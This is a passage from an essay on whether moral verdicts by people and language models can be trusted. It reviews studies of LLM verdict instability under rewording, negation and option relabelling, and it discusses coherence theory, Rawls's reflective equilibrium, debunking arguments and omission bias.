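The point-of-view effect is clearly more than noise, but much of it may come from removing the forum's jargon rather than changing the point of view. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other version kept the first person and mainly removed the jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", and it still changed 21.3%. The models' training data probably includes the forum's language along with the replies such posts receive.

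If the versions are equivalent and each dispute has one right answer, a flip rate of 24.3% means at least 12% of the verdicts were false. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a rewrite can subtly change how responsible someone seems, and some flips may be reasonable responses to that.

Verdicts changed more often in the less clear-cut disputes. Those that blamed both sides changed 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed only the other party. In 58% of all changes, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse, which would have mattered to the person asking.

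Changing the instructions had effects of similar size or larger. On 100 of the original posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where companies put their standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the post changed 55%. In a larger sample, removing the instructions reduced the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%.

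The 55% is probably too high, because a model had to infer each verdict from a free-form reply, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time. The drop in blame is still large enough to matter. A model that blames people when a researcher asks it for a verdict may mostly comfort them when they tell it their story.

Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. They disagreed most on cases where they checked or reconsidered a conclusion while reasoning. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the disagreement.

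### "Should" and "should not"

Anyone who agrees that a man should rob a store has to disagree that he should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used this rule to test 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". They also responded to two longer statements about saving the daughter, and answered each version 30 times.

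Across the dilemmas, four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, agreed with 24% of the statements that said "should" and 23% of those that said "should not". The headline result counts every disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement of the act, so it shows endorsement rising from 24% to 77% when the wording changes from "should" to "should not". The models don't seem to favour the act so much as to usually answer "disagree" and pay little attention to the word "not".

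Elkins and Chun checked the scoring by having two people read 198 responses. Of the 102 responses scored as endorsements, the readers judged that 39 weren't, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed the act. Based on their readings, the estimated rate of genuine endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller difference than the original scoring showed. A judge could coherently reject both statements if it thought the act permissible but not required, but the readers found only one response that expressed this view.

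The larger commercial models were mostly steadier. Elkins and Chun score each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four statements. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gaps, at 0.18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.71, which was larger than one small model's. These gaps rely on the same flawed scoring, and the longer statements differ by more than the word "not", so the gaps are better used as a rough guide than as a ranking.

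Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.20 with reasoning on and 0.47 with it off. This is more encouraging than the result for reasoning models on the Reddit disputes, but it comes from a single pair of models. Random sampling doesn't explain the effect of negation, because the average gap grew when the researchers set the temperature to 0 for seven models.

### Option labels and contradictory answers

Some models respond to the form of a question so strongly that their answers reveal almost nothing about their moral views. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, called "Case 1" and "Case 2". Renaming them "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from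 Llama 3.1 70B.

The temperature was 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had not. Just separating the parts of the prompt with double bars changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so randomness probably accounts for no more than that, and the new labels had some effect of their own.

Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the earlier experiment. In about three-quarters of the scenarios that set people against pets, choosing Case 1, the first option, meant sparing the pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value pets above people. Llama 2 7B leaned towards Case 1. Once the researchers balanced the order of the options, several models showed no clear preference on many of the questions. A tester who hadn't varied the order could easily have mistaken a habit of choosing the first option for a moral view.

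Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions in longer answers. They wrote four scenarios, including the one about the mother with dementia, and three versions of each scenario in the style of each of three moral theories. They translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Overall, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the duty-based versions of the dementia case, where seven of the nine pairs conflicted.

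Even 18% may overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. The study's example of a conflict is a pair of answers from Llama 3.1 8B about the dementia case. In one, the model concludes that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, but someone could accept both. Some versions of the question were also about opposite acts. For example, "this" meant the lie in one prompt and telling the truth in another. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from random variation.

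### Which results may not apply to newer models

The table lists the models in the other studies. Developers have since released successors to many of them.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | OPT (five sizes), Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
| Oh and Demberg | OLMo (two versions), Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
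| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B; reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B |
| Elkins and Chun | Grok 4.1 (with and without reasoning), Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, Qwen3 8B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.2; small open-weight models: Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 1B, Granite 3.3 2B |
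| Nokhiz and colleagues | Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B |

The results on option labels and on ignoring "not" are the least likely to hold at full strength in large models, because the worst figures come from small ones. Llama 3.1 70B was much less sensitive to new option labels than Llama 2 7B. The contradiction rates from Nokhiz and colleagues also come only from small models, so they are weak evidence about large commercial models.

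There is more reason to expect that paraphrasing will still affect newer models' verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models, including the most recent in any of these studies, and rewording shifted the verdicts of eight by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the largest shifts, so even recent, capable models can be sensitive to wording. But the paper used only three scenarios, which is too few to tell how often a newer model would behave this way.

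A newer model may also have been trained on the published dilemmas, as the three models that never traded on inside information perhaps were. A hospital that wants to know how stable its model's verdicts are would do better to write its own cases and keep them private.

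## Coherence and reflective equilibrium

A coherence test compares a judge's verdicts on different cases with one another and with the judge's principles and other beliefs, whereas a stability test compares repeated verdicts on one case. A judge can pass either test and fail the other. An ethicist's verdicts are stable but incoherent if she always says that a doctor must not lie to a dying patient and that a nurse may, but can't name any difference between them that matters. Someone who becomes a utilitarian at forty may have coherent views both before and after the change but give opposite verdicts on the same case.

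Street holds that coherence is part of what makes a judgement correct. Most people who don't share this view need a reason to think that coherent beliefs are more likely to be true before they can learn anything from coherence.

### More than the absence of contradiction

Beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together. Suppose the doctor believes that he must never mislead a patient, that telling this woman she will recover would mislead her, and that he may tell her she will recover. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't. A tester who compares answers two at a time, as Nokhiz and colleagues did, would miss the conflict.

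Beliefs can be consistent even if they have nothing to do with each other, such as "lying is wrong" and "Paris is in France". Coherence also requires beliefs to support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several accounts of this support. A. C. Ewing required each belief to follow logically from the rest, which almost no real set of beliefs achieves. C. I. Lewis required only that each belief be more probable if the others are true. For example, someone might believe that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these beliefs follows from the other two, but each is more probable if the other two are true.

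BonJour listed five criteria for coherence. Coherent beliefs are consistent with each other and with what the believer thinks probable, have many strong inferential connections, don't split into unrelated groups, and leave few anomalies unexplained. He said little about how to weigh these criteria against each other, so they may not determine which of two judges is more coherent when one has better-connected beliefs and the other has fewer anomalies.

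Later philosophers tried to turn coherence into a single number. One measure divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name John, the first measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 10. If both say only that it was John, Paul or Mary, the first still gives 1 but Shogenji's falls to about 3.3. The first measures how fully the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's is also higher when the claim they agree on is more specific. Philosophers haven't settled on either measure, or on any of the more complicated alternatives.

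### When fit is evidence of truth

Lewis argues for trusting coherence with an example about witnesses. Several rather unreliable people who haven't spoken to each other tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but they could have told so many different false stories that they would be unlikely to agree on one by chance. The best explanation of their agreement is that they are telling the truth.

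The argument could apply to a single judge who has more than one way of reaching a verdict. Suppose the ethicist can imagine a case vividly and see how it strikes her, or she can apply a principle she learned elsewhere. Each method gives the right answer with probability r, neither influences the other, and before she starts, "permissible" and "wrong" are equally likely to be right. Both methods are right with probability r² and both are wrong with probability (1 − r)². If they agree, the probability that their shared answer is right is therefore

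r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

| Chance that each method is right (r) | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 36% | 31% |

If two sources are each better than a coin toss, an answer they agree on is more likely to be right than an answer from either alone. If each is only as good as a coin toss, their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, and if each is worse, agreement makes the answer less likely to be right. More sources strengthen the effect in both directions. When ten independent sources agree, the answer is about 98% likely to be right if each source is right 60% of the time, and about 2% likely if each is right 40% of the time.

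The formula fails if one method copies the other. If the ethicist's principle is only a summary of how such cases usually strike her, the two methods will always agree, and the agreed answer will be right 70% of the time, as if she had used only one method. If the second method copies the first in half of cases and works independently in the rest, an agreed answer is right about 75% of the time.

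Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that agreement between independent witnesses can't support a claim if their reports have no credibility of their own. BonJour accepted that the witnesses must be independent, but thought that enough agreement would force us to conclude that they were telling the truth, even if their reports had no such credibility. If a report on its own doesn't change the probability of a claim, then the witness was just as likely to make it whether the claim was true or false. A second such report, independent of the first, doesn't change the probability either, as the row for r = 0.5 shows. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the conclusion people usually draw from these results, which is that each report must support the claim by itself before coherence can add anything.

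Defenders of BonJour have disputed what it means for a report to lack credibility. William Roche thinks BonJour meant only that the claim has a 50% chance of being true after one report. With ten suspects, such a report raises John's probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. But on the usual understanding, these reports had credibility from the start. Huemer later rejected his own proof because he thinks it defines both independence and lack of credibility badly. He showed that on his new definitions, reports that seem worthless individually can together support a claim, though not that they must. BonJour gradually gave up the theory.

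Lewis's witnesses also had an advantage that moral judges often lack. Many false stories were available, so two mistaken witnesses would probably contradict each other. Suppose each witness picks the culprit from ten equally likely suspects, is right 40% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If two witnesses name the same person, they are right 80% of the time. A yes-or-no moral question has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken judges always agree. If two judges who are each right 40% of the time give the same answer to such a question, they are right only 31% of the time.

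Coherence among moral beliefs is evidence of truth only if the beliefs are somewhat independent of each other and have some initial credibility. Beliefs within one mind are rarely independent. An ethicist's upbringing may have shaped both her principles and her reactions to cases. A language model uses the same weights to state a principle and to apply it, and if developers have trained it to be consistent, its answers will be consistent whether or not they are right.

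### Can a more coherent set be less probable?

Even when both conditions hold, a more coherent set of beliefs may be less likely to be true than a less coherent one. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994 with a detective story, but the Stanford Encyclopedia uses a simpler example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both claims could be true. Yet adding a claim to a list can't make it more likely that everything on the list is true. The three claims are more coherent than the first two but, Klein and Warfield would say, less probable.

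Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores Rick's report, which is new evidence. Suppose there is initially a 49% chance that Tweety is a bird that flies, a 49% chance that he is some other kind of animal and can't fly, a 1% chance that he is a penguin, and a 1% chance that he is another flightless bird. Each informant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 8%. After Rick has spoken, the chance that all three are right is about 14%, so the larger set is more probable as well as more coherent.

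Whether an added belief helps thus depends on where it came from. Suppose the ethicist condemns the deathbed lie but approves of the lie to the mother with dementia, then reconciles the two verdicts with a principle about who can make use of the truth. If she had separate grounds for the principle, she may be in the position of someone who has just heard from Rick. If she invented it to save her verdicts, she has no new evidence, and Klein and Warfield are right that she has added another claim that could be false.

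Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found a deeper problem in 2003. They compared sets of claims that start out equally probable and come from equally good sources, which are independent and individually credible. They showed that the quality of the sources can affect which set is more probable after the sources report. The table gives a made-up example with three claims in each set and one source for each claim.

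| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any reports** | | |
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 30% |
| Exactly two false | 70% | 0% |
| All three false | 0% | 60% |
| **Chance that all three are true after the sources affirm them** | | |
| Sources right 70% of the time | 32% | 36% |
| Sources right 95% of the time | 89% | 86% |

The claims in set B tend to be true together or false together. This makes set B more credible when the sources are poor, because three sources are less likely to all be wrong than two are. When the sources are very good, the main risk is that a single source is wrong, and set B is more exposed to that. If a measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their probabilities, ranking A above B gives the wrong result when the sources are right 70% of the time, and ranking B above A gives the wrong result when they are right 95%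 of the time. Ranking the sets equally also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

Olsson reached a similar result from a simpler case, in which two witnesses report the same thing and we revise our opinion of their reliability as they speak. He let the claim's starting probability vary. If a measure scores the pair of reports differently for different starting probabilities, then for some initial level of trust in the witnesses, it will give the higher score to the less probable pair.

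These theorems rule out a guarantee, but Staffan Angere argues in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) that coherence can still be a fallible indication of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the more coherent set was more probable in most cases in his computer simulations, on nearly all the established measures. Some critics also think the theorems hold too little fixed when they compare sets, though holding enough fixed makes the link between coherence and truth trivial. Olsson himself accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. The hospital could reasonably treat an adviser's contradictions as a warning, but it would have much weaker grounds for hiring whichever of two advisers had the higher coherence score.

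### Rawls's competent judges

If coherence can only strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility, a moral judge needs credible beliefs to start from. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed a way to choose them without first deciding which moral judgements are true.

Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge. Such a judge is at least normally intelligent and knows both ordinary facts about the world and the facts of the case. He is reasonable, meaning that he follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, so he can imagine what each means to the person who has it and weigh it as carefully as if it were his own.

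Rawls wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them. This would be circular if accepting the principles made someone competent, so he defines competence without reference to a person's verdicts or principles. Of his criteria, intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness help people find things out in any field, but sympathetic knowledge is more specific to ethics and not quite neutral. Someone who thinks parents should weigh their own child's interests more heavily than a stranger's may object to a test that requires judges to treat every interest as their own.

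He then set seven conditions for a considered judgement:

1. The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment.
2. The judge doesn't stand to gain from it personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
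5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. Competent judges have, by and large, given the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
7. The judge didn't reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls calls the sixth condition stability, but he means agreement between judges as well as steadiness over time. The seventh is meant to keep judgements independent of the principles they are used to test, since a verdict deduced from a principle can't test it.

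These conditions exclude much of the evidence in the debate over moral reliability. The dying woman's son fails the second condition because he has so much at stake. The trolley dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave to people online fail the third because they are hypothetical. The Reddit disputes are real, but verdicts from a model that reads only the narrator's post fail the fourth, because the model lacks the other side's account. A defender of considered judgements could therefore say that the experiments measured how steady people and models are in poor conditions. But the third condition would also exclude the imaginary cases that philosophers rely on most, and nobody has shown that verdicts meeting all seven conditions are more often true. Rawls argues only that it would be unreasonable to expect good verdicts from people who are frightened, partial or ignorant of the facts.

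*A Theory of Justice* (1971) set looser conditions for a considered judgement. The person making it must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, and some confidence in the judgement. Rawls had also largely shifted his focus from a group of competent judges to a single person's moral sense. Joseph Raz objected to the demand for confidence, since a hesitant judgement can be sound. A man with far-right convictions, for example, may feel only a faint and confused sympathy for equality. If he has to discard it before he starts, he loses the belief most likely to correct the others.

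### Adjusting principles and judgements

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when they have adjusted their principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit. Suppose the ethicist starts with three judgements:

- The doctor must not tell the dying woman that she will recover.
- The child may tell the mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store.
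- A surgeon may tell a nervous but clear-headed patient, who has asked about the risks, that there are none.

She tries the principle that one must never deceive a sick person. It fits the first judgement but conflicts with the other two. She is very sure about the mother with dementia, who would otherwise hear of her husband's death every morning as if for the first time. So she narrows the principle to sick people who can remember the truth and act on it. This fits the first two judgements but still conflicts with the one about the surgeon. She could add an exception for surgeons, but can think of no reason for it except to save her verdict. She then remembers that she picked up this view as a trainee from a senior surgeon who disliked long conversations. She drops the judgement and keeps the revised principle.

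Rawls described this last type of step in 1951. People often blame others for traits that they could not have chosen to change. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame and accept the rule. Rawls thought that the ability to overturn judgements in this way was a mark of a good principle. Ideally, we should also find out what caused the mistaken judgement, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. The ethicist's memory of the surgeon provides that kind of explanation.

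So far she has reached only a narrow equilibrium, which means she has found principles that match her initial judgements and smoothed out a few irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar that describes how someone speaks. A grammar can describe a person's English perfectly without providing any evidence that what they say is true.

To seek a wide equilibrium, the ethicist must also consider rival principles, even ones that have never appealed to her, such as the utilitarian view that a lie is right whenever it does more good than any alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she must also weigh the arguments for and against each principle and draw on whatever she has reason to believe about psychology, personal identity or medicine. Evidence about whether patients want to hear a terminal prognosis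 is relevant here, as is any theory about what makes someone with dementia the same person from one day to the next. She may revise any of her initial judgements, and could end up approving of the deathbed lie. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and argument, but nobody can, so Rawls treats a wide equilibrium as something to approach.

The background beliefs help only if they have independent support. Norman Daniels therefore requires that they not rest on the same moral judgements that support the principle. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. He defends this with the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. If he accepts the second theory only because it protects his original conviction, he has counted that conviction twice. He would then use the two-source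 formula to arrive at 0.84 when his evidence supports only 0.7.

Following all this advice may still not lead to a unique answer. Rawls accepted that the order in which someone reflects could affect the views they reach. The ethicist might have kept her judgement about the surgeon if she had considered it first and built her principle around it. Both sets of views could have been coherent, yet they would lead to opposite answers for the nervous patient.

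### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold most firmly are the most credible. If they aren't credible to begin with, making them fit together produces a coherent fiction. Lewis required the same initial credibility of his witnesses. If a man's moral intuitions about foreigners are right 40% of the time, he will feel more confident when two of them agree, but their shared answer is less likely to be right than the answer from a single intuition.

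Singer distrusts some moral intuitions because of how he thinks they evolved. People who think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley on to one person usually think it wrong to push a large man into its path. Singer suggests that pushing triggers an emotional response that evolved when our ancestors could only kill at close quarters, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until the last century or two. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that we shouldn't build moral theories on such reactions.

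Defenders reply that Brandt and Singer have described a poor use of the method. In a wide equilibrium, Singer's account of evolution is one of the background theories, and a person who finds it convincing should hold the judgement about pushing less confidently, or drop it. Singer's claim that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter morally is also a considered judgement, since biology alone couldn't establish it. So his argument looks more like a good example of reflective equilibrium than an alternative to it.

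This reply works best against prejudices that depend on a factual mistake. The man with bad intuitions about foreigners may also believe that they commit most of the crime in his town, and police records could show him that they don't. If he accepts the records and still thinks that foreigners' suffering counts for less, he will have a reason to change his view only if he holds another moral belief that conflicts with it, such as the belief that suffering is equally bad for anyone who feels it. Many prejudiced people hold a belief like that, at least weakly. Caligula doesn't, so considering a wider range of beliefs and evidence won't give him a reason to change.

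### Unreasonable starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make the point with a stranger example, a man who judges, in one crowded place after another, that he is morally required to kill a few people at random. Because he is calm and well informed, has nothing to gain and feels no doubt, his judgements seem to count as considered ones under the 1971 conditions. If he finds a principle that fits them, and keeps it after reading everything that moral philosophers have written, he has reached a reflective equilibrium, but nobody would call his view reasonable.

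One remedy is to admit only judgements that are reasonable or justified to begin with. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject this because it requires a separate way to identify those judgements, which is what reflective equilibrium was supposed to provide. They would rather admit a bad judgement and hope that reflection removes it than decide at the start which moral views are acceptable.

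Rawls's conditions of 1951 deal with the random killer more easily. He appears to lack sympathetic knowledge of his victims' interests, and his verdicts fail the sixth condition because other competent judges don't share them. Rawls lost much of this protection when he shifted his focus to the individual. Even under the 1951 conditions, a prejudiced verdict can pass the sixth if a society's respected judges all share the prejudice.

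T. M. Scanlon replies that we can admit that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without admitting that he is justified. We should compare his initial judgements and later choices with ours, and ask at each point who chose better. The random killer is then like a creationist who follows correct laboratory procedure but refuses to give up creationism. We blame his bad results on his starting point, not on laboratory procedure.

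Scanlon's answer seems right, but it makes equilibrium less useful as a test of reliability. If two people can both follow the method properly and only one of them is justified, then reaching equilibrium doesn't distinguish them. An outsider who wants to know which of them to trust has to use her own moral judgement to compare their starting points. The hospital could learn a good deal by asking the ethicist how she arrived at her views, but it couldn't treat her equilibrium as proof that her judgements are reliable.

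### McPherson's challenge

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, argues that the method fails at the tasks that make people want a method in ethics. These include settling disputes about how to do ethics, such as whether we may appeal to outlandish cases, and answering doubts about whether ethical inquiry can succeed at all. He mentions four such doubts: ethics lacks science's record of success, its disagreements are deep and persistent, emotion and self-interest may shape our moral beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could discover objective facts from an armchair.

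McPherson's argument about these doubts starts from Rawls's purpose for the method, which was mainly to describe and compare people's moral conceptions while setting aside the question of which is correct. McPherson asks whether this description is the goal or only a step towards it. If it is the goal, the four doubts don't undermine the method, because one can describe an unreliable moral sense as accurately as a reliable one. But then the method doesn't answer the original question of what is right. If the description is only a step, somebody still has to explain how to get from what people think to what is true, and the doubts apply in full to that explanation.

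Critics complain that, in disputes about method, wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate every objection. When Singer objects that judgements about unusual cases are unreliable, its defender replies that this claim is one more thing to consider. Singer called a method this accommodating close to vacuous. Scanlon concedes most of the charge but denies that the method is empty, because it forbids treating any one class of moral beliefs as justified in advance or leaving out any class of considered judgements. Brandt and others have proposed methods that break these rules, so the rules do exclude something. But they don't determine how much weight an outlandish case should get, which is what the parties to McPherson's dispute wanted to know.

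The best answer to the demand for vindication is probably one that Rawls gave in 1951. We judge the rules of inductive logic, which we use to assess how strongly evidence supports a theory, in much the same way as we judge moral principles. We look at how careful people weigh evidence in ordinary life and in science, look for principles that fit, and sometimes use a principle to correct a habit. Nobody can prove these rules reliable without relying on them, and the same is true of sense perception, so critics who demand such a proof only in ethics should explain why.

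McPherson's contrast with science offers a possible explanation. People who reason well about evidence build bridges that stay up and predict eclipses correctly, and they would sooner or later discover a bad rule of evidence when bridges collapsed. An ethicist has no comparable way to discover that her principle about deceiving the sick is wrong. Rawls made his comparison conditional on people having a capacity to know right from wrong, as they have one to know truth from falsehood. If they do, reflective equilibrium is a sensible way to use it. He thought that finding principles that pass his tests would itself be evidence of the capacity. But those tests all depend on what competent judges accept on reflection, so a group of judges who shared the same error could pass them too.

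## Freedom from known biases

The ethicist gave up her judgement about the nervous patient partly because she remembered picking it up from a surgeon who disliked long conversations. The memory suggested that she would have held the judgement whether or not it was true, though it didn't prove the judgement false. A tester can examine any judge in the same way, by finding out what causes the verdicts and whether those causes have anything to do with right and wrong.

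### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to a moral verdict, it runs as follows:

1. A particular cause produced the verdict.
2. That cause doesn't track moral truth, because it pushes people towards the verdict whether or not the verdict is true.
3. So the verdict is unjustified, unless something else supports it.

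The verdict may still be true. The surgeon could have been right about nervous patients by luck.

Psychologists can test whether something influences a moral judgement by changing it and seeing whether the judgement changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn et al., 2026) mentions experiments that linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. If a voter disapproves only when the room smells bad, it seems obvious that the cause doesn't track the truth, since a smell has no bearing on whether two men should be allowed to marry. But the claim that the smell is irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, even if nobody disputes it.

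In other cases, people dispute whether the factor influencing a judgement is morally relevant. Suppose the doctor permits the deathbed lie when the woman is crying and forbids it when she is calm. If her distress gives him a reason to comfort her, he has noticed something that matters, but if she has a right to the truth however she feels, her tears have misled him. An experiment could show that her crying affects his judgement, but not whether that effect is a bias.

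How a tester can use an influence therefore depends on how widely people agree that it is irrelevant and whether anyone is free of it.

| Influence on the verdict | Examples | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant on almost every view | Order of the options, typeface, a smell in the room | Vary it and count errors from the changed verdicts |
| Contested | Physical distance, acting or allowing, who the agent is | Count errors only after taking a side in a moral dispute |
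| Pervasive | Evolution, upbringing | Look for indirect evidence, since no unaffected judge exists for comparison |

Changes to option labels, which Oh and Demberg tested on language models, belong in the top row, and distance belongs in the middle row. Singer thinks a child dying far away has as strong a claim on us as one drowning in a nearby pond, while his critics think we owe more to people close by. Singer would therefore see a bias in someone who helps only the nearby child, but his critics may consider it good judgement.

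### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act that has the same result. Calling it a bias assumes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter in itself.

A tester who compares people's verdicts on two versions of a case has to settle a moral question before she can say who made mistakes. Suppose that in one version of the deathbed case, the doctor tells the woman she will recover. In the other, her son tells her so while the doctor stands by and doesn't correct him. Either way, the woman ends up with the same false belief. Of a hundred people who judge both versions, 60 condemn the lie and accept the silence, and 40 give the same verdict twice. If the two versions are morally equivalent, each of the 60 has made one mistake, so at least 30% of the 200 verdicts are false. If the lie is wrong and the silence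 is permissible, the 60 are right both times and each of the 40 has made one mistake, so 20% of the verdicts are false.

The philosopher James Rachels argued that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead to get an inheritance. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other finds his cousin slipping under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that it may make no difference between two such villains and still matter in other cases. If allowing a death were always as bad as causing one, someone who spends spare money on a holiday instead of famine relief would be in much the same position as a killer.

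*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the greater good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. Further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same tendency and a bias towards answering "no". A final study compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and its results suggested that this training was probably the source of the biases. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, omission bias is common in people too, but the yes–no bias appeared only in the models.

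A tester who always asks "Should I act?" can't tell a bias towards saying "no" from a bias towards inaction, because "no" always means inaction. Suppose a model says yes to "Should I report him?" in 20% of runs, and yes to "Should I refrain from reporting him?" in 40%. It favours reporting in 20% of runs under the first wording and 60% under the second, an average of 40%. Across both wordings, it says "no" 70% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the wording would say "no" half the time, since yes to one question means no to the other.

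The yes–no bias is good evidence of error, because hardly anyone thinks that the right choice depends on which option the question names. The comparison with people is weaker evidence of error. The models may be further from the truth than the Americans were if acting and allowing are morally equivalent, but they may be closer if the Americans gave the distinction too little weight.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that correcting a bias involves a similar moral choice. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. An engineer who removes the car's preference for inaction makes the car turn, which is no more neutral than letting it carry on. They consider keeping whichever biases work well in practice, but someone would have to decide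 what counts as working well. They extend the argument to the yes–no bias, where it seems much less convincing because an engineer can remove that bias without deciding whether the car should turn.

### Can psychology discredit a moral verdict?

The relevance problem also affects an argument from neuroscience. Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas, and linked the verdict against pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others to emotional responses. Greene and Singer took this as a reason to distrust the verdict. Selim Berker objects that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. An emotional response to killing at close quarters discredits the verdict only if killing at close quarters is morally no worse than killing from further away, and anyone who accepts that premise can reject the verdict without the scans.

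Berker seems right that the scans can't replace the moral premise. But people can still learn something about themselves from psychology. A man may think he objects to pushing because it uses the victim as a tool, and then learn from an experiment that he objects just as strongly to any death caused by physical contact. If he already thinks that contact is morally irrelevant, he has a reason to distrust his judgement.

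Regina Rini argues that the man's judgement that contact is irrelevant must have psychological causes too. To defend it, he has to show that those causes track moral truth, which requires another moral judgement with causes of its own, and this could go on forever. If he stops at a judgement he hasn't examined, a critic can ask why he didn't stop earlier and keep his original verdict about pushing.

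An argument about bias can reasonably rest on a judgement that both sides accept. If the ethicist and the doctor agree that typeface is irrelevant to whether the doctor may lie, either can use that judgement against the other without first investigating why they agree. Their agreement doesn't make the judgement true, but it lets them continue the argument. Someone who assumes that the difference between acts and omissions is morally irrelevant must defend that assumption when arguing with a person who thinks the difference matters.

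### Street's Darwinian dilemma

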